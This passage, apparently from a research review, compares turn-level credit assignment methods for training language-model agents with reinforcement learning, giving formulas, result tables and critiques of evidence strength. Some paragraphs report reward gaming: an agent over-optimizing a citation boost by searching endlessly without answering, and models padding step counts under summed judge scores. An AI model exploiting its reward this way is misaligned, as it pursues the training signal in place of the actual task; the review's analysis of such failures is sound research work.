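Hindsight methods wait until the episode is over and use what happened to judge each turn. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the policy itself. Their method, TRIAL, takes each recorded output and computes its token probabilities twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that also contains the result of the action. For token $y$,

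$$\Delta=\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid\text{history and result})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid\text{history}).$$

If a click has a probability of 0.6 and the resulting page lowers it to 0.3, then $\Delta=-0.69$, and training makes the click less probable. A positive $\Delta$ makes a token more probable.

TRIAL also weights each turn by the average $|\Delta|$ over its tokens, divided by the average over the whole run. Three equally long turns with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The mean weight is always 1, so the weights only redistribute the signal between turns.

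This signal adds a second objective, since it moves the policy toward what the model would have written if it were given the result. It can also be misleading. If the next page shows a blue shirt, the agent probably clicked on the blue shirt, so the model may assign that click a higher probability whether or not it was a good choice. Zheng and colleagues note that the size of the gap doesn't measure a turn's causal importance. MONA protects against multi-step cheating by using approval given without seeing the results of an action, and credit that depends on results lacks this protection.

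Two control versions separate the effect of the extra signal from the effect of its weights. One gives every turn a weight of 1, and the other shuffles the weights among the turns of a run. All figures are success rates with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Version | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.9% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Hindsight, equal weights | 60.0% | 57.5% | 62.8% |
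| Hindsight, shuffled weights | 66.4% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| TRIAL | 68.6% | 68.7% | 75.2% |

On WebShop, assigning the weights to the right turns clearly helped. The evidence from ALFWorld is much weaker. Shuffled weights gave well over half of the gain over equal weights there, and TRIAL's remaining leads of 2.2 and 4.5 points are about the size of the sampling error on 140 and 134 games. Every result comes from one training run.

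*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hindsight across runs. It embeds each turn with its history and gives higher scores to turns that resemble those in successful runs. Similar turns get similar scores, which limits the variance but introduces some bias. Over three seeds on seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged about 44%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO.

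### Self-Credit: the agent cites its own useful turns

Agents that search for a long time can run out of context, so some systems have the model replace its history with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model cite in each summary the turns that contained critical evidence, then treats these citations as a judgment of which turns mattered.

A model could cite everything, so the method checks the citations against the other runs in the group. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents. Each cited turn's advantage is multiplied by a weight that depends on which runs cite a matching turn:

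| Runs that cite a matching turn | Weight in a successful run | Weight in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes, no failures | $w_s$, the largest boost | – |
| At least two failures, no successes | – | $w_f$, an extra penalty |
| Both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Only this run | $\beta$, an ordinary boost | 1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B reached 47.0%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 41.4% for the best competing method. Qwen3-8B reached 40.6%, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 32.1% for the best competing method. SUPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO, whose agents worked without summaries, because it writes summaries but gives every turn the same advantage. It scored 36.9% with the 32B model and 32.1% with the 8B model. The test set has only 83 questions, so the 32B model's lead over the best competing method is about five questions.

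The clearest measured sign in these papers of an agent exploiting turn credit comes from an ablation with the 8B model. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5%. The model searched excessively and didn't commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think this probably happened because the model over-optimized the credit boost.

This could happen if the boost applies only to positive advantages. In a group with one success in four, a search that makes no difference gets an advantage of +1.73 in a quarter of cases and −0.58 in the rest, which averages to zero. Multiplying only the positive advantage by 1.5 raises the average to +0.22, so training favors whatever the model tends to cite, useful or not. The method also boosts the final answers of successful runs, so this bias may not explain the model's failure to answer.

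Separate learned judges have a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work on a method called PURE, which found that adding up a judge's scores for individual steps can lead models to write at length instead of solving the problem. PURE scores a solution by its worst step, so extra steps can't raise the score.

### ProAS: comparing a run with known solutions

The ProAS method of Ding and colleagues compares each action with a graph of steps from successful runs. In a successful run, it sets an action's advantage to zero if the action isn't in the graph. In a failed run, it multiplies the advantage at turn $t$ by $D_t/\bar D$, where $D_t$ is the number of turns from $t$ onward that made no progress and $\bar D$ is the average of $D_t$ over the run.

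$D_t$ never rises during a run, so the earliest turns always get the heaviest penalty. In Run C, the nine turns from the wrong edit onward made no progress, and $\bar D$ is 6. The three useful opening turns therefore get 1.5 times the normal penalty, the same as the wrong edit, while the last turn gets a sixth of the normal penalty. ProAS makes credit assignment worse for those opening turns.

Adding ProAS to GRPO still raised success on ALFWorld by 16.7 points with the 1.5B model. The best combinations of ProAS with existing methods reached 91.9% success with that model and 94.3% with a 7B model.

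### How strong is the evidence for finer credit?

Zhang's survey audits 42 papers for equal budgets, ablations and uncertainty. The same three criteria are useful for judging the eight methods described here.

| Method | Source of the turn signal | Tested on | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-GRPO | Search results checked for the answer | Questions with one search | 7B |
| GTPO | Format checks, similarity to correct code | Mainly mathematics with code | 3B, 7B |
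| BEACON | Milestones from the environment | ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld | 1.5B, 7B |
| TRACE | Predictability of the correct answer | Long searches | 4B, 30B |
| TRIAL | Results of each action | ALFWorld, WebShop | 1.7B, 3B |
| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity to successful turns | Search questions, a crafting game | 3B, 7B |
| Self-Credit | The model's own citations | Long searches | 8B, 32B and a small Gemma model |
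| ProAS | Graph of successful runs | ALFWorld, WebShop | 1.5B, 7B |

Training two methods on the same number of episodes doesn't make the comparison fair if one also gets milestones, solution graphs or correct answers at every turn. The useful control is a version of GRPO that receives the same information in its total reward. MT-GRPO's comparison includes this control, so it is better evidence for credit assignment than its two-turn task might suggest. BEACON's lead over GRPO, in contrast, reflects both better credit assignment and knowledge of the subgoals.

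The computation required is also a concern, especially for methods that restore states. TRIAL needs an extra pass over every output, but Jiang and colleagues' step scores add only about 0.8% to training time.

Ablations support the general idea more than any particular rule. Real milestones did much better than random ones, and TRIAL did much better on WebShop when each weight was applied to its own turn. But *Coverage, Not Targeting* found that moving credit onto turns with visible progress did worse than spreading it evenly, and TRACE did worse than GRPO when it spread credit too far.

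Many of the reported gains are small compared with their uncertainty. A 95% success rate measured on 128 ALFWorld tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between training runs add to that. Several methods now score above 90% on ALFWorld, so the benchmark can no longer rank them reliably. It can still show that they beat GRPO, because their lead with small models is more than 10 points in several studies.

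Results from ALFWorld may not carry over to other tasks. GiGPO consistently beat GRPO there, but it did worse on BrowseComp-Plus with both models in the TRACE experiments. In the Self-Credit experiments, it beat GRPO by 4.9 points with the 32B model but trailed it by 1.6 points with the 8B model. On GAIA, another set of research questions, it scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 34.3%. A likely reason for the weaker results is that GiGPO finds fewer exact state matches in search histories.

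Software engineering is the largest gap in this evidence. None of the eight papers trains an agent to repair a large codebase over dozens of turns, and some of their signals would not transfer to that task. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the log-probability of a correct multi-file patch would reliably measure progress, and they suggest using signals from running the code instead.
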